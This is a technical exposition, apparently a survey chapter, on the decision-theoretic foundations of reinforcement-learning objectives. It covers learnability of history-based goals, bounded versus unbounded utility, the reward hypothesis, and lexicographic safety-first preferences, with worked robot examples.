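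An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for every ε and δ, some finite number of samples is enough to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

Every continuous objective is learnable in this sense. To prove it, choose H so that histories with the same first H steps differ in score by at most ε/3. Give each H-step history the score of one arbitrary endless continuation, and pay that score as a reward at step H. If we treat each partial history as a state, we have an ordinary finite-horizon problem, for which suitable learning algorithms already exist. A policy within ε/3 of the best for the shortened problem is within ε of the best for the original, because shortening can misjudge each of the two policies being compared by up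 to ε/3. (The paper's own proof allows for two of these three errors, but the slip affects only the constants.)

The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Yang and colleagues deliberately omit the common requirement that the number of samples grow only polynomially. A robot with 10 states and 4 actions has more than 10^105 state-action sequences of length 66. Ordinary discounted reward allows much faster methods because each reward depends only on the current state and action.

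Yang and colleagues also show that an objective is continuous, and therefore learnable, if a program can compute its score to any desired accuracy. The program must produce each approximation after reading finitely many steps of the history, so later steps can't change the score by much. This covers reward machines, which let rewards depend on a finite memory of past events. They construct a learnable objective that isn't continuous, but conjecture that their condition covers most or all of the learnable objectives in the literature.

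Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing behaviour over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an agent can learn a goal in this language if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has met it. "Stay upright for two steps" meets this condition, but many goals that are easy to state do not, including "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay upright".

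Their counterexample places a robot at a junction in one of two environments. In the first, one action takes the robot to its destination with probability p, and the other takes it into a ditch with probability p. Otherwise, either action leaves it at the junction. In the second environment, the actions' effects are swapped, so the robot cannot tell the environments apart until it leaves the junction. In either environment, repeating the right action eventually gets the robot to its destination with probability 1.

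The robot can't tell which action is right until it has left the junction. Its chance of leaving within N tries is at most 1−(1−p)^N. If p is one in a billion, a million tries give only about a 0.1% chance. For any number of tries, some p is small enough to make the chance negligible, and the robot can then only guess. If it guesses wrong and repeats that action forever, it ends up in the ditch with probability 1.

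With discounting, the robot loses very little by choosing the wrong action. If arriving at step t is worth 0.9^t and p is one in a billion, the right action is worth only about nine billionths. Without discounting, an event can count in full however late it happens, so a tiny error about the environment can completely change a policy's value.

The goal "always avoid the ditch" fails in the same two environments, even though its utility function is upper semicontinuous. A best policy therefore still exists when utility jumps upward, but the jumps can prevent an agent from learning it.

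We can avoid the problem by assuming more about the environment, such as a known lower bound on p, or by replacing the goal with a discounted version that matches it only in a limit the agent never reaches. Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that one such replacement is learnable for any fixed discount factors.

### Why weak convergence requires bounded utility

If an agent has finitely many actions and percepts, the set of its infinite histories is compact, so a continuous utility function on that set has a highest and a lowest value and is therefore bounded. Some other sets of outcomes, such as all possible sums of money, aren't compact. On those sets, whether utility must be bounded depends on which lotteries the agent has to rank and which lotteries count as close together.

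The usual notion of closeness for lotteries is weak convergence. Lotteries Aₙ converge weakly to A if the expected value of every bounded continuous function under Aₙ converges to its expected value under A. When the outcomes form a list of separate items, this means the probability of each outcome converges.

Suppose the lottery Aₙ gives an outcome worth n² with probability 1/n and an outcome worth 0 otherwise. As n grows, the probability of the n² outcome goes to 0, so Aₙ converges weakly to a sure outcome worth 0. But its expected utility is (1/n) × n² = n, which grows without limit. Every Aₙ is therefore at least as good as a sure outcome worth 1, but their limit is worse, which violates topological continuity.

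Any utility function with no upper bound allows a sequence like this, and one with no lower bound allows its mirror image. So an expected-utility maximiser can satisfy topological continuity under weak convergence only if its utility is bounded. If its utility is bounded and continuous, it satisfies the axiom by the definition of weak convergence.

Mixture continuity is a weaker condition. If the agent only ranks lotteries with finitely many prizes, every expected utility is finite and changes linearly with the mixing weight, however large the prizes' utilities are. The original vNM axioms therefore allow unbounded utility over such lotteries.

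A stronger notion of convergence, based on the Wasserstein distance, allows unbounded utility in more cases. The Wasserstein distance between two lotteries is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one into the other. Suppose we measure the distance between outcomes by the difference in their utilities, and Aₙ gives utility n² with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Turning Aₙ into a sure 0 means moving a probability of 1/n over a distance of n², so the Wasserstein distance between them is n. Because this distance grows with n, the lotteries don't converge to a sure 0, and the agent can value each Aₙ at n without violating continuity.

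With this notion of convergence, expected utility is continuous whenever utility is continuous and grows at most in proportion to distance. Whether expected utility is continuous can therefore depend on how we measure distance. Suppose we measure it in dollars, and utility is the square of the number of dollars. A 1/n² chance of n dollars, and otherwise nothing, is 1/n away from a sure $0. As n grows, these lotteries converge to a sure $0, which has utility 0, but their expected utility is always 1. The Wasserstein distance also applies only to lotteries whose average distance from a fixed outcome is finite, which rules out the St Petersburg lottery.

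### The St Petersburg lottery and Christiano's results

In the St Petersburg lottery, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes k tosses, the prize is worth 2^k. Each possible k contributes 2^(−k) × 2^k = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

Concave utility of money solves the problem only for some prizes. If the prize is 2^k dollars and utility is the square root of wealth, starting from zero, then the lottery has an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as receiving about 5.83 dollars for sure. But if the prize is 4^k dollars, its utility is 2^k and the expectation is infinite again. For any utility function without an upper bound, some choice of prizes makes the expectation infinite.

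An agent that values this lottery at infinity violates even the weaker continuity axioms. Any mixture of the lottery with a sure 0 is infinitely valuable if the lottery has positive weight, and worth 0 otherwise. No mixture is exactly as good as a sure 1, so solvability fails. The Archimedean axiom fails because every mixture that gives the lottery positive weight is better than a sure 1, and the axiom requires some such mixture to be worse.

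We might respond by dropping expected value and ranking such lotteries in some other way. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, showed that this leads to trouble even without assuming a utility function, completeness or transitivity. His first result uses three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: A is never both better and worse than B.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, such that each one after X₀ is worse than an even gamble between X₀ and the next. X₀ itself is worse than an even gamble between X₀ and X₁.
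- Dominance: if we replace every part of a mixture with something better, the whole mixture gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Consider the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

Suppose we replace each outcome of L with the even gamble that is better than it. By dominance, the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, … the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …, just as L does. The two lotteries are the same, so L is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

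Christiano's second result assumes prizes that are unboundedly good and unboundedly bad, but needs only a weaker form of dominance, under which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. They then contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expectation. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than 0, so the whole lottery is worse than 0. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the second with the third, and so on, every part is better than 0, so the whole lottery is also better than 0.

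The two groupings describe the same probability distribution over prizes, so an agent that ranks distributions has to treat them alike. The proofs don't depend on summing a series that doesn't converge, so one commenter's objection that the terms of such a series can't legitimately be regrouped doesn't apply.

### Universal priors

An agent that gives every computable hypothesis some positive probability has to consider lotteries like St Petersburg, so it can't avoid these results. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, for an agent with such a prior, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

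The result depends on the fact that short programs can describe enormous stakes. A universal prior gives a hypothesis a probability that roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it. A program can specify a number m in about 2 log₂ m bits, then search through possible outcomes until it finds one worth at least 2^m. That hypothesis has a probability of at least about 1/m², up to a constant factor, so it contributes at least about 2^m/m² to expected utility. This contribution grows without limit, from about 10 at m = 10 to over a million at m = 30, so the sum can't converge. An unbounded utility function that grows very slowly has the same problem, because the program just searches for longer.

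De Blanc's proof uses a sequence similar to the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the largest output of any halting program up to a given size and eventually outgrow every computable function. Evidence doesn't remove the problem. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* points out that a program can contain all of the agent's past observations and still predict enormous future stakes.

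*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment. If the agent's utility is unbounded, computable and determined by its perceptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc acknowledges in the abstract that the proof may use one "not-so-plausible" assumption. He lists four ways to avoid the conclusion: a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, an uncomputable one, a bounded one, or a smaller set of hypotheses. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest, since it guarantees convergence.

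### The cost of a bound

Christiano also considers giving up unbounded utility the easiest way out, but bounded utility has a drawback. Suppose the value of N years of happy life is N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. A life of 999,000 years is worth 0.999. The agent would refuse to swap it for a 99.8% chance of a longer life and a 0.2% chance of immediate death, however long the longer life, because the gamble is worth less than 0.998. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this kind of attitude timidity. Any bounded utility function leads to something similar once outcomes get close enough to the bound.

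Some people say that they don't have such preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, wrote that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life without any upper limit. On this view, if someone's values conflict with a theorem about lotteries, that is a reason to reconsider the theorem's other assumptions.

Several commenters on Christiano's post would restrict which lotteries are allowed. An agent can keep unbounded utility if every allowed lottery makes extreme outcomes so unlikely that its expected utility is finite. Finite mixtures of these lotteries also have finite expected utility, but infinite mixtures may not, so dominance over infinitely many parts applies only when the resulting mixture is itself allowed. Christiano replied that his beliefs don't seem to satisfy this restriction, because his uncertainty about how many happy people there could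 be already gives a divergent expectation, as in the St Petersburg lottery. De Blanc's theorem gives his reply some support, since a computable penalty for high stakes in the prior would have to override the preference for simple hypotheses.

Other commenters would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that this restriction fits with unbounded utility. His parents' choices about how to raise him affected every decision he might later face, so if there are infinitely many such decisions, his parents faced a lottery with infinitely many outcomes.

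Dropping dominance, for instance by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal, also avoids the contradictions. But an agent whose prospects were already infinitely good would then be indifferent to doubling the probability of every good outcome. Christiano suggests that someone committed to utility unbounded in both directions stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and compare uncertain situations in some other way. He does not work out a replacement, so an agent following this suggestion would give up expected utility without yet having another rule for choosing.

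## When preferences reduce to a reward signal

Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise expected total reward instead of comparing whole histories. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy for this to be true.

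### A reward that depends on the whole past

Call each step of a run an event, consisting of what the agent observes and the action it takes. A history is then a finite sequence of events. Under the vNM axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. When event e follows history h, we can pay the agent the resulting change in utility:

r(e; h) = u(h·e) − u(h),

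where h·e is h with e added at the end. Each utility added at one step is subtracted at the next, so the total reward equals the utility of the full history.

The vNM axioms alone therefore imply the reward hypothesis if rewards may depend on the entire past. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that expected utility theory separates the choice of reward from the mechanics of the environment, so the designer can choose rewards without knowing how the environment works.

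Such a reward is rarely practical. Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions, and its designer wants it to turn a different way each time. A right turn at the second junction should earn 1 if the robot went left at the first and 0 if it went right. Computing this reward takes one bit of memory, but in general the reward for an event could differ after every history. With two possible events per step, there are about 10^30 histories of 100 steps.

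Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest event, and such a reward requires a further axiom.

### From memorylessness to a recursion

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom called memorylessness. Let e·A be the lottery A with event e put in front of every history. Memorylessness requires that

A ≽ B if and only if e·A ≽ e·B,

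for every event e and all lotteries A and B that can follow it. What has already happened never changes how the agent ranks the possible futures.

A recursive formula for utility follows from the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem. Fix an event e, and let uₑ(h) = u(e·h). The expected value of uₑ under a lottery A is the expected utility of e·A, so by memorylessness uₑ ranks all lotteries exactly as u does. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and scale. There must therefore be a number r(e) and a positive number γ(e) such that

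u(e·h) = r(e) + γ(e)u(h).

If h is empty, this becomes u(e) = r(e), so the reward for an event is the utility of that event alone. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three events gives

u(e₁e₂e₃) = r(e₁) + γ(e₁)r(e₂) + γ(e₁)γ(e₂)r(e₃).

This is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor depends on the event and can be greater than 1.

Suppose only two events are possible: the robot delivers a parcel (d) or waits (w). We can set r(d) = 1, because the scale of utility is arbitrary. Three break-even points determine the other numbers:

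- The robot is indifferent between nothing happening and a lottery with a 20% chance of d and an 80% chance of w. So 0.2 + 0.8r(w) = 0, and r(w) = −0.25.
- Waiting and then delivering is as good as a 55% chance of an immediate delivery and a 45% chance of nothing. So −0.25 + γ(w) = 0.55, and γ(w) = 0.8.
- One delivery is as good as a two-thirds chance of two deliveries and a one-third chance of nothing. Two deliveries are therefore worth 1.5, and γ(d) = 0.5.

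These answers determine the utilities of all 2,047 histories of up to ten events. For example, waiting and then delivering twice has utility −0.25 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.95.

The undiscounted sum of rewards requires γ(e) = 1 for every event. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive it from a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past affects neither which future is better nor by how much. A fixed discount factor can also be expressed this way, because discounting by 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the run ends after each step.

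### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness with an axiom that mentions the discount factor directly. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every event e and all lotteries A and B,

1/(1+γ(e)) (e·A) + γ(e)/(1+γ(e)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(e)) (e·B) + γ(e)/(1+γ(e)) A,

where γ(e) is between 0 and 1. In terms of utility, this means that the gap between e·A and e·B is γ(e) times the gap between A and B. If γ(e) = 1, both sides are even gambles, and the agent doesn't mind which of the two futures e delays.

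For the robot, e stands for waiting, A for a delivery and B for nothing. The weights are 5/9 and 4/9. The left side gives a 5/9 chance of waiting and then delivering, and otherwise nothing. The right side gives a 5/9 chance of only waiting and a 4/9 chance of an immediate delivery. Both are worth about 0.306.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves the Markov Reward Theorem, which states that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r(e) and a discount factor γ(e) for each event e such that u(e·h) = r(e) + γ(e)u(h) for every history h, and expected u represents the preferences. Temporal γ-indifference means that, for any histories A and B, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives e·A with probability 1/(1+γ(e)) and B otherwise, and the second gives e·B with probability 1/(1+γ(e)) and A otherwise. The formula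 follows from setting B to the empty history, equating the expected utilities of the two lotteries, and multiplying by 1+γ(e).

The two extra axioms are nearly equivalent. Memorylessness allows discount factors above 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude from their main theorem. They also state that the axioms are equivalent once γ(e) can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that it is positive, and the equivalence fails at zero. If γ(d) = 0, nothing after a delivery matters, as in a task that ends when the parcel arrives. The robot is then indifferent between all futures that follow a delivery, even if it would otherwise prefer some to others, which violates memorylessness.

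Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for recovering both numbers from preferences. It compares single events with the same events repeated twice, since u(e·e) = (1+γ(e))r(e). One wait is worth −0.25 and two are worth −0.45, so γ(w) = −0.45/−0.25 − 1 = 0.8, as before. If an event has a reward of exactly 0, this comparison can't determine γ(e), and we would have to follow the event with something else.

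The theorem covers lotteries over finite histories, so comparing policies on runs that never end requires a further rule. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over histories so far is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule natural but only one of several options. The rule leaves two policies unranked if the one with the better lottery keeps changing forever.

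### What each axiom contributes to planning

With these rewards and discount factors, the Bellman equation for a Markov decision process becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

The memorylessness axiom lets v depend on the current state alone, because the past only adds a constant to the agent's utility and multiplies the utility of what follows by a positive number, which doesn't change the best action. The independence axiom lets the agent find the best continuation from each next state separately and then combine them. The continuity axiom makes the value of a state a single number.

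A ranking of lotteries may satisfy independence but not continuity, or neither. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines when a best policy still exists in these cases. Their motivation is that language models and other systems are trained on people's comparisons of outputs, and existing guarantees for such training assume that some reward function generated the comparisons.

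Each run has a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many observations and actions. A history starts with an observation, and each step adds an action and then another observation, whose probabilities may depend on everything before it. A history is attainable if some policy has a positive chance of reaching it. For a policy π and a history h, let D(π, h) be the lottery over complete runs that results from starting at h and following π. The policy π is optimal if D(π, h) ≽ D(π′, h) for every attainable history h and every other policy π′, so it must be best from every point the agent could reach, not only from the start.

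Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that such a policy exists. Suppose a robot sees a green light, chooses whether to press a button, sees a second light, chooses again, and sees a third light. The second and third lights are each green or red with equal probability, whatever the robot does. It scores lotteries over complete runs as follows:

- If the run is certain to begin "green, don't press, green", the score is the expected number of presses.
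- Otherwise, the score is minus the expected number of presses.

This ranking is complete and transitive because it comes from a numerical score. At the start, the second light could still be red, so the second rule applies and the best plan is never to press. But if the robot doesn't press and the second light is green, the first rule applies, and pressing scores 1 while not pressing scores 0. No optimal policy exists, because it would have to press at that point to be best from there, but not press to be best from the start.

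Consistency rules this out. It requires that if A ≽ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≽ αB + (1−α)C for every lottery C and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Independence also requires the converse. The robot violates consistency because it prefers "green, don't press, green, press" to the same run without the press. When each is mixed with a run that begins with a red light and has no presses, it reverses this preference.

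Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the ranking of lotteries over attainable runs is complete, transitive and consistent, then a deterministic optimal policy exists. They also show that a policy is optimal if, at every attainable history before the end, following the policy is at least as good as taking any single action and then following the policy. This condition generalises the Bellman equation to preferences without numerical values.

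The proof works backwards from the end of the run. We assume π is best from every history at the next step and compare it with another policy at the current step. The other policy's lottery is a mixture over what could happen next. Consistency ensures that replacing its continuation in each branch with π's doesn't make the mixture worse. Consistency also ensures that a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it, and a best action exists because there are finitely many actions.

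This argument doesn't require continuity, so the robot that ranks avoiding loss strictly above punctuality has an optimal policy over any fixed number of steps, even though no single reward function expresses its preferences. A list of ranked rewards can express them.

Consistency also allows some preferences that violate independence. Suppose an agent scores a lottery by its expected utility, which is never negative, if there is no chance of a crash, and at −eᵖ if the chance of a crash is p > 0. The agent prefers an on-time parcel to a late one, but is indifferent between them if we add a 1% chance of a crash to each. This indifference violates independence, but it doesn't violate consistency because the preference never reverses.

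A further condition must hold for an agent with limited memory to behave optimally, because it has to act the same way after any two histories it can't tell apart. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that it can behave optimally exactly when each group of indistinguishable attainable histories of the same length shares at least one optimal action.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward can always express the task of following a given deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that this can be done by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. A task can also be a set of acceptable policies or a ranking, and in a 2021 paper David Abel and colleagues found examples of both that no Markov reward captures.

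The robot that should turn a different way at each junction violates memorylessness, because its preference at the second junction depends on which way it turned at the first. It should prefer to go right after a left turn and left after a right turn. A reward that makes left–right better than left–left must be higher for turning right at the second junction, but that also makes right–right better than right–left, which is the wrong order.

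Adding the first turn to the robot's state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on it. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much of the past an agent must remember in general. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan that could follow, and remain equivalent after any further step. Under his axioms, which include continuity and dynamic consistency but not expected utility, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that supports a recursive valuation. With suitable limits on the available actions, solving the Bellman equation over these memory states gives a policy that is optimal given the full history. In the worst case, no two histories can share a memory state, and the agent has to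 remember everything.

The designer can sometimes supply the missing information. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends the agent rewards based on those observations.

In another example from the 2021 paper, a policy is acceptable only if it chooses a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. That assumption seems reasonable if a goal is about what happens, but not if the designer also cares what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

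### Constrained problems

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping another expected total within a limit. Suppose a robot can take a road, which gives a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, or a footpath, which gives no reward and causes no damage. Expected damage must be at most ½, so the robot can't always take the road. The best policy is to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of ½ and average damage of ½.

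The robot strictly prefers the coin toss to both routes, so it violates independence. It also violates solvability if it ranks every lottery within the limit above every lottery outside it. It then ranks the coin toss above the footpath and the footpath above the road. But any mixture of the coin toss and the road that puts positive weight on the road exceeds the limit. The robot ranks such a mixture below the footpath, so no mixture ties with the footpath.

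Subtracting a penalty for damage from the reward doesn't reproduce this ranking. The robot always takes the road if the penalty is below 1 per unit, and always takes the footpath if it is above 1. At exactly 1, both routes are worth 0, so the coin toss ties with every other policy, including those that break the limit.

The problem is still easy to solve. Expected reward and expected damage are both linear in the occupancy measure, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Here, if x is the chance of taking the road, we maximise x subject to x ≤ ½. (Related methods work for concave functions of the occupancy measure.)

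Bowling and colleagues suggest that what an agent should do after a history shouldn't depend on alternatives that never happened, a further requirement that counts against such goals. Once the coin has picked the road, expected damage is 1, and a robot that applied the limit again would switch to the footpath. The coin toss therefore makes sense only if the limit applies to the plan as a whole. An operator with a thousand robots and a damage budget of 500 could have good reason to apply it that way, but could also treat the fleet's day as one outcome and send exactly 500 robots by road, without randomising.

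### Comparing ways to specify goals

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each ordered pair, it proves whether, in every finite environment, the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can.

Some of the differences come from continuity. With a Markov reward and a fixed discount factor below 1, a small change to a policy changes its value only slightly, but its long-run average reward can jump. Suppose a robot earns 0 per step at its depot and 1 per step after leaving for good. Its long-run average is 1 if it leaves with any positive probability at each step, and 0 if it never leaves. Bowling and colleagues can accommodate most comparisons of average reward because they allow a discount factor of 1, so whether these goals count as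 Markov reward depends partly on the definition.

Other goals can't be expressed by any utility function on histories. An agent might want a certain history to have a probability of at least ½ but not care about raising it further. Expected utility is linear in that probability, so it can't increase until ½ and then stay flat. Applying a step function to the expected return expresses this goal. But a formalism that can express more goals of one kind can often express fewer of another. Linear temporal logic can express some goals that Markov rewards can't, but it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces one history, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

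Subramani and colleagues conclude that no option is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. But they didn't study tractability systematically, and they considered only policies that depend on the current state alone. An agent that can remember its first turn can satisfy goals that such policies can't.

### Values without a common scale

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the completeness axiom excludes some reasonable goals. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that we may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Chang observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward function has to place all outcomes on one scale, so it can't express the view that two of them have no common measure.

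Saying that two options are equally good is a much stronger claim than saying that they are incomparable, even though an agent has to choose something in either case. If two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other, whereas a slightly happier society may still not be comparable with a more just one. A designer who writes a single reward for happiness and justice has to choose an exchange rate between them, even if nothing in the original goal supports one rate over another.

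Abel and colleagues recommend that designers check what the five axioms exclude before writing a reward function. They also recommend considering other ways of describing goals where the axioms don't fit, but they don't propose abandoning reward.

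## Ranked priorities: utility without continuity

A pair of numbers for each lottery can represent the preferences of the delivery robot that ranks avoiding loss strictly above punctuality, though no single utility function can. The first number is minus the chance of a lost parcel, and the second is the chance of an on-time one. The robot prefers the lottery with the higher first number and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. We call this comparison lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter at which they differ.

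The lottery A = (0.7, 0.3, 0) from the first section has the pair (0, 0.7), B = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has (−0.5, 0.2), and their mixture M = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has (−0.2, 0.5). The robot therefore ranks A above M and M above B. It also ranks a parcel that is certain to be late, with the pair (0, 0), above M, because M has a 20% chance of losing the parcel.

### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can always be represented by a ranking of this kind. Each outcome x has a vector of utilities (u₁(x), u₂(x), …), and A ≽ B exactly when A's vector of expected utilities is lexicographically at least as high as B's. If continuity also holds, the vector needs only one entry, as in the vNM theorem.

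With finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether A is better than B depends only on the direction from B to A. If one move across the triangle of lotteries is an improvement, so is every move in the same direction. Combining two improvements gives another improvement, so the improving directions form a convex set, and the worsening directions are its mirror image. We can draw a straight line through the origin that separates the two sets (in higher dimensions, a plane). The utility u₁ measures how far a move goes towards the improving side. It determines every comparison except those between lotteries that differ by a move along the line, and for these we repeat the argument within the line.

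Each repetition uses up one dimension. The set of lotteries over n outcomes has n−1 dimensions, so the vector needs at most n−1 entries. The robot has three outcomes, and its vector needs two entries.

As with a vNM utility, we can rescale and shift each entry of the vector without changing the ranking, but we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. If we subtract 1,000 times the chance of loss from the robot's second number, no comparison changes, because the second number counts only when the chances of loss are equal. The numbers therefore don't define an exchange rate between loss and punctuality.

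The first priority can be average payout rather than safety. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, considers an investor who prefers the gamble with the higher average payout and breaks ties in favour of lower variance. Variance is not linear in the probabilities, but it equals E[x²] − E[x]², so when two gambles have the same average, the one with lower E[x²] has lower variance. The investor's ranking can therefore be represented by the vector (E[x], −E[x²]), whose entries are both linear. This investor prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100, but prefers a flip between $0 and $100.02 to either.

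With infinitely many outcomes, the vector may need infinitely many entries. Nakamura gives an axiom that limits it to n entries by ruling out any chain of more than n differences in value in which each is infinitely smaller than the one before. The vector's length matters for agents that act over time, because they have infinitely many possible histories. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to histories, but their finite vector requires an extra assumption.

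To see why, suppose the only possible event is a fault. A robot compares lotteries by the chance of no faults, breaking ties by the chance of exactly one, then exactly two, and so on. This ranking satisfies Hausner's three axioms. It also satisfies memorylessness, because adding a fault to the start of every history shifts these chances by one place and changes no comparison. The ranking never ties two different lotteries, but if the vector had only d entries, at least two different lotteries over the first d+2 histories would have to tie.

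We can replace the vector with a single number if we allow infinitely small numbers. The pair (−0.5, 0.2) then becomes −0.5 + 0.2ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that an ordered number system of this type can represent any complete ranking of a suitable set of gambles, provided the ranking meets a coherence condition. The condition is roughly that no finite set of trades the agent accepts adds up to a loss. (Whether agents with ranked priorities are exploitable in other ways is a question for a later section.)

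In such a system, the robot's utilities are ε for an on-time parcel, 0 for a late one and −1 for a lost one. A late parcel is then exactly as good as a gamble that loses the parcel with probability ε/(1+ε) and otherwise delivers it on time. So a break-even point exists if probabilities can also be infinitely small, and solvability fails only because ordinary probabilities can't be infinitely small.

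### An infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the vector has or what they mean. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom that settles both. They pick out one critically unsafe outcome, D, and call every outcome that doesn't tie with it safe. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for all lotteries A and B over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

εD + (1−ε)A ≺ B.

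Any chance of D, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery.

This violates continuity whenever the agent prefers one safe lottery to another. Suppose A and B are safe and A ≻ B, so that A ≻ B ≻ D. The mixture pA + (1−p)D is worse than B for every p below 1 and better than B at p = 1. The agent is never indifferent between the mixture and B, so solvability fails. The Archimedean axiom fails too, because the agent won't accept any chance of D, however small, to get A instead of B.

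If continuity still holds among safe lotteries, then an ordinary vNM utility u represents the agent's preferences over them. Every other lottery combines a chance α of safety with some safe lottery A, and its vector is

(α − 1, αu(A)).

The first entry is minus the chance of disaster. The second is expected utility with a disaster counted as 0, which equals αu(A). Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, but that would be u(A), without the factor α that makes the entry linear in the probabilities. This factor doesn't affect the ranking, because the second entry is used only to compare lotteries with the same α.

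Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved a mirror-image result for infinitely good outcomes, with one extra entry for each level of infinite value. His main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good.

For an agent that acts over time, memorylessness again gives a recursive formula for utility, but rewards become vectors and a matrix replaces the discount factor:

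u(e·h) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(h).

The matrix Γ(e) has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so lower priorities never affect higher ones. Under Safety First, its rows are (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)) for any event that doesn't end the run, where r(e) now stands for the ordinary reward in the second entry. If the future h has the vector (v₁, v₂), then

u(e·h) = (v₁, (1 + v₁)r(e) + γ(e)v₂).

Here 1 + v₁ is the chance that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose γ(e) = 0.9, and the robot earns a reward of 3 and then faces a future with a 10% chance of disaster and a second entry of 5. The vector is (−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 5) = (−0.1, 7.2). The reward of 3 counts only in the 90% of runs that end safely, because a run that ends in disaster is worth (−1, 0) whatever the robot earned before.

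Earlier work on ranked rewards usually discounted each reward separately, which is equivalent to using a diagonal matrix. The robot would then keep the reward of 3 even in runs that end in disaster. This can change which policy is best when two policies are equally safe but one earns most of its reward just before its accidents.

### Planning with ranked rewards

Suppose the robot can choose between three routes:

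| Route | Chance of a crash | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.2% | 100 |
| Canal path | 0.1% | 55 |
| Footpath | 0.1% | 40 |

The agent rules out the road on safety, then chooses the canal path for its higher reward. The same method works for a Markov decision process. We solve the Bellman equation for the first reward and, in each state, keep only the actions with the best value. Every policy that uses only these actions is optimal for the first reward. We then solve for the second reward using only the remaining actions, and repeat this for each reward down the list.

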